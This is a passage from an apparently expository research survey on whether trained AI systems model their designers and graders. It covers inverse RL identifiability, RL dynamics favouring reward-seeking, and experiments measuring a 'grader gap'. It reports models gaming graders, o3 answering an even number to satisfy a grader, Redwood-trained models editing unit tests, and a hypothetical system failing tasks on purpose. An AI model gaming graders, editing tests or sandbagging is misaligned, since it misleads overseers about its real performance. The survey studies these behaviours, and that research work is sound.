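The straight path favored an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path favored one even more strongly, because its balloon was hard to reach and reaching it outweighed the wasted steps. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-following triangle's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls. The program also could not have inferred that desire, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

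For the triangle that changed goals, the agent mixture was the better explanation only because the researchers had allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent mixture scored 92.1 and the device explanation was better. Similarly, a system that expects one fixed purpose could fail to detect a designer who changes purpose partway through training.

#### Can behavior reveal an agent?

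In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behavior. Their test is whether a system's responses to its inputs are the best possible for some goal in some environment. They prove that for every deterministic system, one with no randomness in its responses, there is at least one combination of goal and environment in which *only* that system's behavior is optimal. The proof needs only an environment where success requires exactly what the system does and any other move rules out success for good. By this test, even a falling stone could be described as an optimal agent that believes it will fail if it leaves its path.

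In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), the same researchers present this as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. They concede that their own framework cannot rank attributions of goals and beliefs, and they doubt that anyone would find the stone's supposed beliefs useful. They suspect that the solution lies in bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited memory and computing power should act.

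In the scoreboard example, the factor of 24,000 depends on the observer considering only four purposes. There are $4^{10}$ ways to assign a puzzle type to each of ten scoreboards. If the observer allows a purpose for every one of these assignments and weights them equally, $M_g$ equals $1/4^{10}$, the same as $M_d$. The same choices then give no evidence of an agent. Orseau and colleagues can accept this, since they call their definition of agency relative and expect the answer to depend on the observer's background knowledge. But it means a system cannot infer an agent from its tasks without some prior idea of which purposes are likely.

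Adding more devices can have the same effect. A script that reads the scoreboard and picks the bottom entry would make the same ten choices. The device mixture above contains no such script because it treats each scoreboard as a separate, unrelated context. In the most general version of the theory, the devices include every computer program. Orseau and colleagues point out that these include an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device is longer than describing it as an agent by at most the length of that interpreter.

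Observing the choices made under different scoreboards will not distinguish the script from a person who wants the learner to improve. As with the Sokoban filter, the difference would show if the script stopped serving its purpose, for example because a fault left the scoreboard showing last month's results.

### What the agent wanted

Even if the system has established that a person chose its tasks, those choices do not determine what the person wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward $R$, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into behavior with whatever skill, bias or confusion the person has. The resulting behavior is the policy $\pi=p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to separate it into $p$ and $R$, both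 of which are unknown.

The observed behavior $\pi$ doesn't rule out any reward, because for every reward some planner produces that behavior. If no other planner does, one that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$ will.

In this example, a designer keeps setting hard tasks, either to teach the learner or to make it fail. Impossible tasks are not available at first.

| Task | Skill gained | Failures in ten attempts |
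|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 |
| Hard | 5 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 10 |

A teacher who wants the learner to gain skill and a designer who wants the learner to fail will both set hard tasks. When impossible tasks become available, the teacher will keep setting hard ones while the designer switches to impossible ones, so an observer can then tell them apart.

But there could be a designer who wants the learner to gain as *little* skill as possible and who reliably picks the worst option for that aim. This designer picks the hard task from the first three, and still picks it when impossible tasks are available, even though those teach nothing and would serve the aim best. No set of options can distinguish this designer from the teacher. In symbols, if $(p,R)$ fits the behavior then so does $(-p,-R)$, where the reversed planner is defined by $-p(R)=p(-R)$.

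#### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out a perverse designer of this kind, absurd as it sounds. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to that length, so the perverse designer is about as simple as the teacher.

Some empty explanations of a designer's behavior are also about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the designer wants nothing and follows the rule "set hard tasks". Another is that the designer's only wish is to follow that rule. Describing either takes little more information than describing the rule itself, and any explanation of the behavior has to contain enough information to produce the rule.

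Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these empty ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step, because the reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. By the same argument, physicists would seem unable to use simplicity to find the laws of nature, because anyone can split the history of the universe into trivial starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. But the problem of the minus signs does not depend on the conjecture.

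The choice between these explanations doesn't affect predictions of the next task, but it matters if the designer's planning changes. If a colleague points out the perverse designer's mistake, that designer will switch to impossible tasks, whereas the teacher has no mistake to correct. The choice also matters for a system that tries to do what its designer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the designer's behavior.

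#### Assuming a rational designer

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming something about the planner. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the person plans ahead and chooses by the same exponential rule as in the designer model, with a known error rate. Even then, perfect knowledge of the person's behavior in one environment leaves one free number in the reward for each state, because a choice can look attractive either for its own sake or for what it leads to.

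Suppose a designer sets drills rather than games 94 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, the exponential rule implies that drills are worth 2.8 more to the designer than games. This difference is $a+\gamma b$, where $a$ is the extra value of drills in themselves, $b$ is the extra value they bring in next week's contest, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is how much next week counts compared with today. If $\gamma=0.9$, the designer may set drills only for their own sake ($a=2.8$, $b=0$) or almost entirely for the contest ($a=0.1$, $b=3$).

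Suppose a less patient colleague, with $\gamma=0.4$, has the same purpose and sets drills 86 percent of the time. The total for this colleague is 1.8. The two equations have only one solution, $a=1$ and $b=2$.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Behavior under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, makes the reward *identifiable*, meaning that enough data will determine it except for an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents the same idea as learning from several experts who share a reward. So varied circumstances help an observer infer what an agent wants, as well as whether there is an agent, but only if the observer already assumes how the agent plans.

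It also helps if the designer makes mistakes. Occasional second-best choices show how close the top two options are, whereas perfect choices show only which one is best. A known bias can also help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behavior doesn't show which one is. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so their path does show it.

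All of this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because assuming near-rationality excludes the perverse designer from the start. But that assumption can be wrong about real people. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a person can depart from each of the standard models of behavior before the inferred reward goes wrong.

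#### Learning how people err

People's errors often follow a pattern. A student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline. The student did not want to miss it, but underestimated how long the paper would take. Similarly, a designer who keeps setting tasks that the learner fails may have overestimated the learner.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn such patterns from data. They simulated people with various biases, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the program then looked for the rewards that would make the network reproduce their moves. The researchers scored each inferred reward by calculating how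 much of the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred one.

A network trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards went on to infer rewards worth 89.5 percent of the maximum on average. A network that had no known rewards but started as an imitation of a perfect planner averaged 86.4 percent. Both did better than the same program with a fixed assumption of perfect planning (67.0 percent) or near-rational planning (79.7 percent). With neither the known rewards nor the rational starting point, the average fell to 2.6 percent.

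That last version nevertheless predicted moves better on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72 percent of the moves of a simulated person who planned perfectly, compared with 64 percent for the version that began as a rational planner. A system can therefore predict someone's choices fairly well and be entirely wrong about what that person wants, so predicting a designer's next task well is poor evidence that a system has understood the designer's purpose.

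#### Sober's objection to design arguments

The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a parallel point about the argument that living things must have had a designer. Weighing this hypothesis against a rival requires saying how probable the features of, for example, the human eye would be if a designer had made it. That probability depends on what the designer wanted and could do. A defender of the argument can add that the designer wanted eyes exactly like ours, which makes the features certain, but then needs independent evidence for that aim. A watch is easier to explain this way because we know a lot about watchmakers.

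Similarly, the hypothesis that somebody chose these puzzles doesn't predict how many of them have short solutions. In the earlier example, 98 percent had short solutions when people wanted a quick test and 18 percent when people were preparing a contest, so if the purpose is unknown, the share could be anywhere in between. The hypothesis that a designer wanted exactly these ten thousand puzzles would explain all of them perfectly but wouldn't help predict the next one.

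Some philosophers think Sober asks for too much, because a strict ban on assumptions without independent support would also rule out clearly sound everyday reasoning. For example, an archaeologist can reasonably conclude that somebody made a strange stone object before knowing what it was for. On this view, a system could guess at a purpose first and test the guess on later tasks, as long as the guess makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

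### Memory, planning and background knowledge

A system also needs the capacity to use the evidence it gets, starting with memory that lasts from one task to the next. In the scoreboard example, a single choice provides no evidence, because both mixtures give exactly $\tfrac14$ after one pick, so the system has to compare choices from different rounds. The coin networks could not have made this comparison in use, because their memory reset before every episode. Their weights did carry information from task to task, but training adjusted them to whole batches at a time, which preserves how often each kind of task comes up much better than what prompted each choice. A language model that works through a long session, or that keeps notes between sessions, is better able to make the comparison.

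The system must also be able to work out what someone else would do to reach a goal. In the grid tests, the program had to solve a separate planning problem for each of the four balloons. Planning as a designer would is harder, because the designer chooses among whole tasks, and the value of each task depends on how the learner will respond to it. The system therefore needs a crude model of itself to predict, at least roughly, how it will perform. The builders of a restricted system also want to leave out that model.

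Small errors in a model of how someone plans can make inferences about their goals much worse. When Shah and colleagues used an exact model of how a simulated perfect planner chose its moves on a grid, the inferred rewards were worth 98.1 percent of the maximum, compared with about 87 percent when a neural network had to learn the planning. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their program also had the advantage of knowing each grid's layout. McGregor and colleagues think that inferring someone's goals and beliefs together from behavior alone would probably take too much computation to be feasible.

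Background knowledge can replace much of that work. A system trained on text about teachers can predict that exercises will tend to get harder, without simulating a teacher's reasoning. Human text contains a great deal of such knowledge, since people write about exams, benchmarks, lesson plans and why researchers filter their datasets. A system trained on this text starts with some information about what unselected puzzles look like and a fairly short list of purposes people have for choosing particular ones.

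A system trained on text can also learn people's habits of interpretation from what they write about one another, such as assuming that a teacher who sets hard tasks means well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people could not agree about one another's motives as often as they do without such shared assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and which observation alone does not supply. They also note that judgments about motives vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

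A system trained only on generated data lacks this list of purposes, and the scoreboard example shows roughly how much that slows the inference. Suppose the system considers 1,000 equally likely purposes, only one of which fits well. After ten varied choices, the factor in favor of an agent is then about 95 instead of 24,000. But each further choice on a new scoreboard multiplies this factor by almost four, so five more choices more than make up the difference. Not knowing the likely purposes therefore delays the inference but doesn't prevent it, unless the purposes the system considers include one for every possible pattern or leave out the right one.

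The range may well be too narrow in a network like TabPFN, because nothing in its training tables pursues a goal. But generated data can contain agents. A system that learns chess through self-play has to anticipate an opponent that plans, which is part of modeling a designer, even though the opponent's only goal is to win. The system would still have to discover that people exist outside the game and choose tasks for reasons. Language models start with all of this knowledge, so experiments on them are weak evidence about whether a network trained only on puzzles could make the same inference.

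## When training favors a model of the designer

A system can have enough memory and background knowledge to infer a designer and still gain nothing from doing so in training. In the extreme case, the system is a lookup table that stores one good action for every training task. It gets perfect scores without representing the reward or anyone who chose the tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a system's higher-scoring attempts more likely, cannot raise those scores further.

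*Physics of RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues from this case that even an infinitely long training run won't necessarily produce a system that reasons about reward. But such reasoning has emerged in real models without anyone intending it. The post uses a small mathematical model to work out when to expect it.

A lookup table is useless on a task it hasn't stored, so a large and varied supply of tasks favors more general methods. The transformers trained on many regression problems moved from memorizing to a general solution that involved no reasoning about reward. A system could also find good actions by working out what the grader rewards, or what the designer wanted. Which method training favors depends on how well each one scores, how quickly it improves, and how often the system uses it to begin with.

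### Equal rewards and unequal starts

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied the role of the starting point in a model with a single task. On each attempt, the system uses method $k$ with probability $q_k$, which depends on an adjustable number $h_k$ through the same exponential rule as before. Method $k$ earns an average reward $r_k$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. Training that follows the gradient of the average reward changes $h_k$ at the rate

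$$\dot h_k=q_k\,(r_k-\bar r),$$

where the dot means the rate of change during training.

Suppose a system tracks task frequencies on 30 percent of its attempts, models the designer on 10 percent, and does something that earns no reward on the rest. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4, and training reinforces the two methods by $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ and $0.1\times0.6=0.06$. The more common method gets three times the reinforcement, although both earn the same reward. Geodesic proved that the ratio between how often a system uses two equally good methods keeps growing for as long as it also uses a worse one.

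Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so luck affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started evenly balanced between two equally good methods ended up with different ones, depending on which the system happened to try early.

Geodesic also applied the model to two motives. One led to good behavior everywhere, while the other led to the same behavior in training but to failure in new situations. Three runs with different starting mixtures of the motives were indistinguishable throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the good motive turned out well in the new situations. A task prior and a designer model are likewise indistinguishable in training while their predictions agree.

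Starting tendencies matter less when the rewards differ. In another example, honest attempts at a task earned an average reward of 0.8 and a cheat earned 1. When the cheat was rare at first, the system learned the honest method, but with enough further training it switched to the cheat. In this model, the method with the highest reward always wins eventually, so with unlimited training the system would learn to model the designer even if doing so earned only slightly more reward.

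That conclusion depends on each method's reward staying fixed. But a system gets better at whatever it practices, so a method that starts with a lower reward can catch up before the other becomes dominant.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* includes this kind of practice. The model divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In environment $i$, meaning one type of task with its scoring, $p_i$ is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking. These attempts earn $x_i$ on average, which the post calls the reward-seeking skill. The other attempts earn $y_i$, the *local skill*, so called because it may consist of habits that help in one environment and nowhere else. The expected reward is

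$$J_i=p_i\,x_i+(1-p_i)\,y_i.$$

The difference $x_i-y_i$ is the *skill gap*. Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying number through an S-shaped curve: $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $x_i=\sigma(u_i)$ and $y_i=\sigma(v_i)$, with $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Following the gradient of the reward, and letting learning in one environment carry over to others, gives

$$\dot z_i=\sum_j C^{z}_{ij}\,\alpha^{z}\,p_j(1-p_j)(x_j-y_j),$$

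$$\dot u_i=\sum_j C^{x}_{ij}\,\alpha^{x}\,p_j\,x_j(1-x_j),$$

$$\dot v_i=\sum_j C^{y}_{ij}\,\alpha^{y}\,(1-p_j)\,y_j(1-y_j).$$

The *learnabilities* $\alpha$ set how fast each quantity can change, and the *transfers* $C_{ij}$ set how much of what the system learns in environment $j$ carries over to environment $i$. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common wherever it gets more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it, and both can in principle reach a perfect score.

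#### One environment

Suppose the system reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand. Those attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, the others succeed 50 percent of the time, and every learnability is 1. The push toward reward-seeking is then about $0.001\times0.3=0.0003$, while the push on the local skill is about $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, over 800 times as strong. By the time the local skill also reaches 80 percent, the share of reward-seeking attempts has risen only from 0.1000 to 0.1001 percent. After that, reward-seeking succeeds less often than the alternative, so its share declines.

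*Physics of RL* describes two ways reward-seeking can win in a single environment. It can start with a higher skill while the local skill improves slowly. In the example, the local skill would have to learn about 1,200 times more slowly. Or the two skills can start out equal, and the reward-seeking one can improve fast enough to pull ahead early.

#### Many environments

Now suppose there are $N$ environments like this one. The tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from each to all the others, and the skills do not carry over at all. The tendency then gets $N$ pushes for every one that a local skill gets. Reward-seeking takes over roughly when

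$$N\,p_0\,K>1,$$

where $p_0$ is its starting share and $K$ is the skill gap added up over the time the local skill takes to catch up. With the numbers above, $K$ is about 0.83.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 12,000 |

If the starting share of reward-seeking is ten times lower, ten times as many environments are needed, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports an approximately straight line in its own simulations and calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the *critical diversity*. In this model, making reward-seeking rarer at the start of training delays it but does not rule it out if the training is varied enough.

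The result depends on unequal transfer. If local skills transferred between these identical environments as well as reward-seeking does, everything would speed up by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference to the outcome. The post also reports simulations with sets of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills and learnabilities. Each environment had a position in an abstract space, and learning transferred better between neighbors. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. The slopes were similar for three arrangements of the environments. The absolute numbers of environments mean little because the simulations rescaled distances in each arrangement to make the results comparable.

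### Costs, arithmetic and designers

The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that an attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, that a single number captures the tendency, and that transfers from different environments add up. It also assumes that getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't improve attempts that involve such thinking. If that last assumption is wrong, reward-seeking emerges more easily, because reward-seeking attempts also benefit from those improvements. The model also assumes that the system is intelligent enough to work out what earns reward, and it ignores penalties for long reasoning, which would discourage thinking about the grader.

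One commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to acquire. A single method that works everywhere might be much easier to acquire than thousands of local ones, in which case training should favor it however rare it is at first. But reasoning about reward may be of little use without local skill. Someone who knows that the grader runs hidden tests still has to write code that passes them. In that case, reward-seeking takes extra effort that the system would do better to spend on the local skill. The commenter's point could therefore shift the prediction in either direction, and nobody has measured how hard these skills are to acquire.

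Another comment was that arithmetic also transfers between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Diverse training should favor anything that transfers well, including arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work. If most of the skill classed as "local" in the model is of this kind, then local skill transfers too, and diversity gives reward-seeking much less of an advantage. The equations cannot be used to determine how much real skill is general.

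According to *Physics of RL*, the same reasoning applies to any pattern of thought that increases reward in a large enough part of training, so the equations can also describe a designer model. The skill gap is the extra reward a system gets by considering what the designer wanted. For the coin networks, the gap cannot be positive once they predict optimally from the counts. It could be positive for a programming task with a vague description, where someone who understands why the task exists can guess a requirement the description leaves out.

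Even there, training selects for what the grader scores. If hidden tests check the missing requirement, modeling the designer and modeling the grader both help. If the tests are faulty, modeling the grader earns more reward. The two are harder to distinguish when a system has no particular grader to model. A reply under the post suggests that such a system might model what a good grader would reward in its situation, which is close to modeling what the designer wants.

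Because the starting share matters, builders could remove information about graders before RL begins. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, supports removing what a model knows about specific training environments and tests, but is wary of removing its general knowledge of how grading works. Models seeking high scores now tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, but do so somewhat less when people judge the work. A model with only a vague idea of automated grading might still learn this literal compliance, because it earns so much reward, and then apply it to work for people. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but offers it to show how hard it is to predict the effects of such changes.

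### Selection in real training runs

The toy model's quantities are hard to measure in a real system. *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which researchers set the skill gap and starting share, then checking whether the shares rise as the equations predict. It describes existing large training runs as too complicated for such a check.

Later work approaches the problem by measuring how training changes a model's outputs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced *trait selection decomposition*. A trait is any property of a model's behavior, such as how often it reasons about its grader. The decomposition measures how much each training pressure contributes to the change in a trait's frequency during RL. The team verified on several models and RL pipelines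 that these contributions add up to the observed change. They also use the decomposition to predict that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training will favor strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The verification doesn't establish this prediction, which also depends on how well such strategies transfer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an explicit formula for the change in a trait. Let $s$ be the trait's score for one answer, for example 1 if the answer involves reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

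$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. The covariance measures selection. The other term measures changes in the scores of the answers themselves. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since the same text always has the same score.

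For example, suppose 10 percent of answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes each of those answers 20 percent more likely. The covariance is $0.1\times1.2-0.1=0.02$, so the trait rises to 12 percent. The trait spreads whether the step favored those answers because the reasoning helped or only because they also tended to be correct for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues use the term *trait hitchhiking* for the spread of a trait that the reward does not target.

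In the toy model, the covariance between an attempt's reward and whether the attempt is reward-seeking is $p(1-p)(x-y)$, the factor that drives reward-seeking in the first of the three equations. Reward-seeking can therefore grow in an environment where it contributes nothing, as long as the attempts that involve it happen to score well.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula on an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the answers, and the researchers controlled how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if no answer had it at the start. Likewise, RL cannot reinforce reasoning about a designer in a system that never produces it, though a large network gives at least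 a tiny probability to a great many answers.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", and the model was rewarded for correct answers whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestion was right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. To test how much the model relied on suggestions, they gave it 512 questions, changed the suggestion on each from one wrong answer to another, and measured how much its answers followed the change.

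Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Summing the covariances over the training steps closely reproduced the measured change.

This match is weaker evidence for a theory of selection than it might appear, because computing $\omega$ requires the models from both before and after the training step, so the formula can't forecast a change that hasn't happened yet. Following the suggestions was also useful in the experiment, since they were right half the time and guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. The models learned that a source was reliable, which didn't require any information about who provided the suggestions or why.

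Direct tests of whether RL increases reward-seeking have given conflicting results so far. Højmark and colleagues found signs of an increase in OpenAI's o3, but vigji could not reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

### What an adaptable system must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that a system that adapts nearly optimally to enough interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Their theorem holds however the system was trained, whereas the accounts above describe how training might strengthen one way of thinking over another.

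The proof treats the system's choices as measurements. Suppose a puzzle solver must choose between a method for short solutions and one for long ones, and earns a point if its method suits the puzzle. An experimenter wants to find out what share $s$ of the puzzles from a certain source the solver expects to have long solutions. The experimenter announces that each puzzle will come from that source with probability $m$ and will otherwise have a short solution. The chance of a long solution is then $ms$, so an optimal solver switches to the method for long solutions when $ms$ passes one half. If it switches at $m=0.625$, then $s$ must be 0.8. A solver could not switch at the right point every time by luck. By changing different parts of the process and observing where the choices switch, the experimenter can reconstruct the probabilities and the causal links between all the variables that affect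 success.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a system with a good enough causal model has the information it needs to adapt to such changes. The information in the model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for adapting.

Applying the theorem to designers is an inference that goes beyond the paper. It holds only if the system handles changes in the designer's aims well. A maze solver that copes with every density of walls must have learned how walls affect routes, but this doesn't show that it learned anything about the person who placed them. If it also copes when the designer switches from teaching to testing, the designer's aim becomes one of the causes of its data, and the solver must have learned how that aim affects the choice of mazes.

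The theorem also assumes that the system has information about each change before it acts, as when the experimenter announces $m$ in the example. A solver that detects a shift in the mixture only after a few hundred mazes can adapt by counting, without representing why the shift happened. Even with an announcement, the required model may be simple. If the designer only ever had two aims, one variable with two values would be enough. This could be the hidden label described earlier, with no representation of the designer's beliefs or options. A system would need a fuller designer model only to handle aims it had never encountered.

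In 2025, Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, extended the approach to systems whose actions affect their environment. They proved that a system able to achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must contain a model of how its environment responds to actions, and that someone can extract this model from the system's choices. For example, an experimenter could give the system 100 tries at a move and have it choose in advance whether to aim for more than $k$ successes or at most $k$. If its choice switches when $k$ is around 30, the move's chance of success in its model is about 30 percent. The extracted model is more accurate when the system can achieve goals that take more steps. A system that optimizes only its next step need not contain such a model.

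This result would imply a designer model only if the designer were part of the environment the system acts on. A system that aims to get easier tasks next month might fail some on purpose today, and to do this well it must predict how the designer will react. A system whose goals don't extend beyond the current puzzle would not benefit from that prediction.

### A predictor with unlimited capacity

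An ideal predictor would not need training to favor a designer model, because it would consider every explanation from the start. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor of this kind. It considers all computer programs that could have generated its data and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This weighting is the *universal prior*. The predictor then drops every program that disagrees with the data. (A version that allows programs to output probabilities lowers their weights gradually instead.)

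Some of these programs simulate a world in which researchers filter puzzles for a purpose. Such a program would be far longer than one that draws puzzles at random. If it were 1,000 bits longer but gave each actual puzzle twice the probability, it would save one bit per puzzle and make up the difference after 1,000 puzzles. A predictor with unlimited capacity would therefore come to model its designers whenever their purposes explain enough about the data to offset the program's extra length. If the data are coin tosses, describing the researchers saves no bits, however long the sequence.

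In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior also contains agents that might try to manipulate its predictions. A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings may evolve. Some of them might realize that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make part of their universe reproduce such a predictor's observations exactly until a moment of their choosing, and after that produce whatever served their interests.

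This explanation might be shorter than the true one. A program for the true explanation has to specify the laws of the predictor's universe and where in that universe the predictor's data come from. The beings could work out which data streams are worth imitating by thinking about who makes important decisions, so a program for this explanation would not need to specify the source of the data. If that saved 50 bits overall, this explanation would start with $2^{50}$ times the weight of the true one.

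Nobody knows whether it would save any bits. The beings would have to spread their efforts over an enormous number of possible predictors, and every imitation takes up part of the limited output that a short program can point to. They would also have to reproduce all the past data without error before they could influence anything. Another objection is that the universal prior ignores the computing time needed to simulate a whole universe. A predictor that gave less weight to slow programs would largely exclude such simulations, but it might also exclude a faithful simulation of its real designers.

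No physical system can run Solomonoff's predictor, and a network with 7 million parameters is too small to simulate a researcher, let alone a universe. It might still have room for a few numbers that track what the researcher tends to do next, if training favors using them.

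## Tests of whether trained models represent their graders

Some researchers now test directly whether training has given a network a model of whoever grades its work. The most developed tests use language models.

High scores cannot show whether a trained model represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its trainers could have corrected this by moving the coin around, because an agent that only ran right would then have lost reward.

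That remedy fails against a system that works out what its grader wants, because such a system earns as much reward on every new task as one that simply tries to do the task well.

### What models write about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes mentions a grader. In one test, a late checkpoint of o3 received a request for a random odd number, along with stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

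Confirmed cases are far rarer in ordinary use. A comment on the LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes figures for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight outside the task's scenario. Manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The commenter suspects these figures are too low.

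Written reasoning is an unreliable measure. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then do something else. Telling the model in the prompt what its grader prefers doesn't work well either, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test. When GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between a grader and users, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. That choice could equally reflect loyalty to users or a guess about what the real grader wanted.

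### Changing a model's beliefs by training

Højmark and colleagues avoid the prompt by changing the belief through further training. They call the method *contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning*.

The researchers pick two parties, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and a choice with no right answer, such as whether Python code builds a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. They write a description of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another of a world in which the leadership wants loops. A language model breaks each description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents cover only what each party prefers and never show an AI model following a preference, because the model under test might copy that behavior.

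One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens (word fragments) in all. Another copy trains on the reverse, with a grader that rewards loops and a leadership that wants comprehensions. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions. With $f$ for comprehensions, $\neg f$ for loops, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the *grader gap* is

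$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If the two copies wrote comprehensions in 70 and 20 percent of their solutions, the gap would be 50 percentage points. When the other party is the developer, this measure is the earlier behavioral test for a designer model with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the model follows the grader more.

A single belief about one party would not be enough. In early trials that described one party at a time, beliefs about that party spread to others, and behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. A single belief may also simply make comprehensions more salient. In the contrastive version, both copies train on the same two coding styles but differ in which party wants which style.

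A habit that already appears 98 percent of the time has almost no room to grow in percentage points, so the researchers also measure gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A rise from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 50 to 51 percent barely changes them. The researchers estimate each rate with the formula from the coin example, using a Beta(1,1) prior, to keep the logarithm finite when a habit appears always or never.

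### Models with a known disposition

To check the method, the researchers built three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. One tried to please users, one the grader, and one OpenAI's leadership. To build each version, they put the original model in simulated workplaces where documents recorded conflicting preferences, and instructed it to serve one party. They kept the runs in which it did so and removed the instruction. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained on the result.

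On short Python problems, the gap between the grader and users always showed which party each version had been trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap was 81 points on comprehensions. On the other three sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned that way too, and training had moved it toward users. A change in the gap is therefore better evidence than its sign at any one time.

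These versions learned from fairly little data, so they may have picked up surface habits. Two open models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained the models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both learned to edit the tests. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend.

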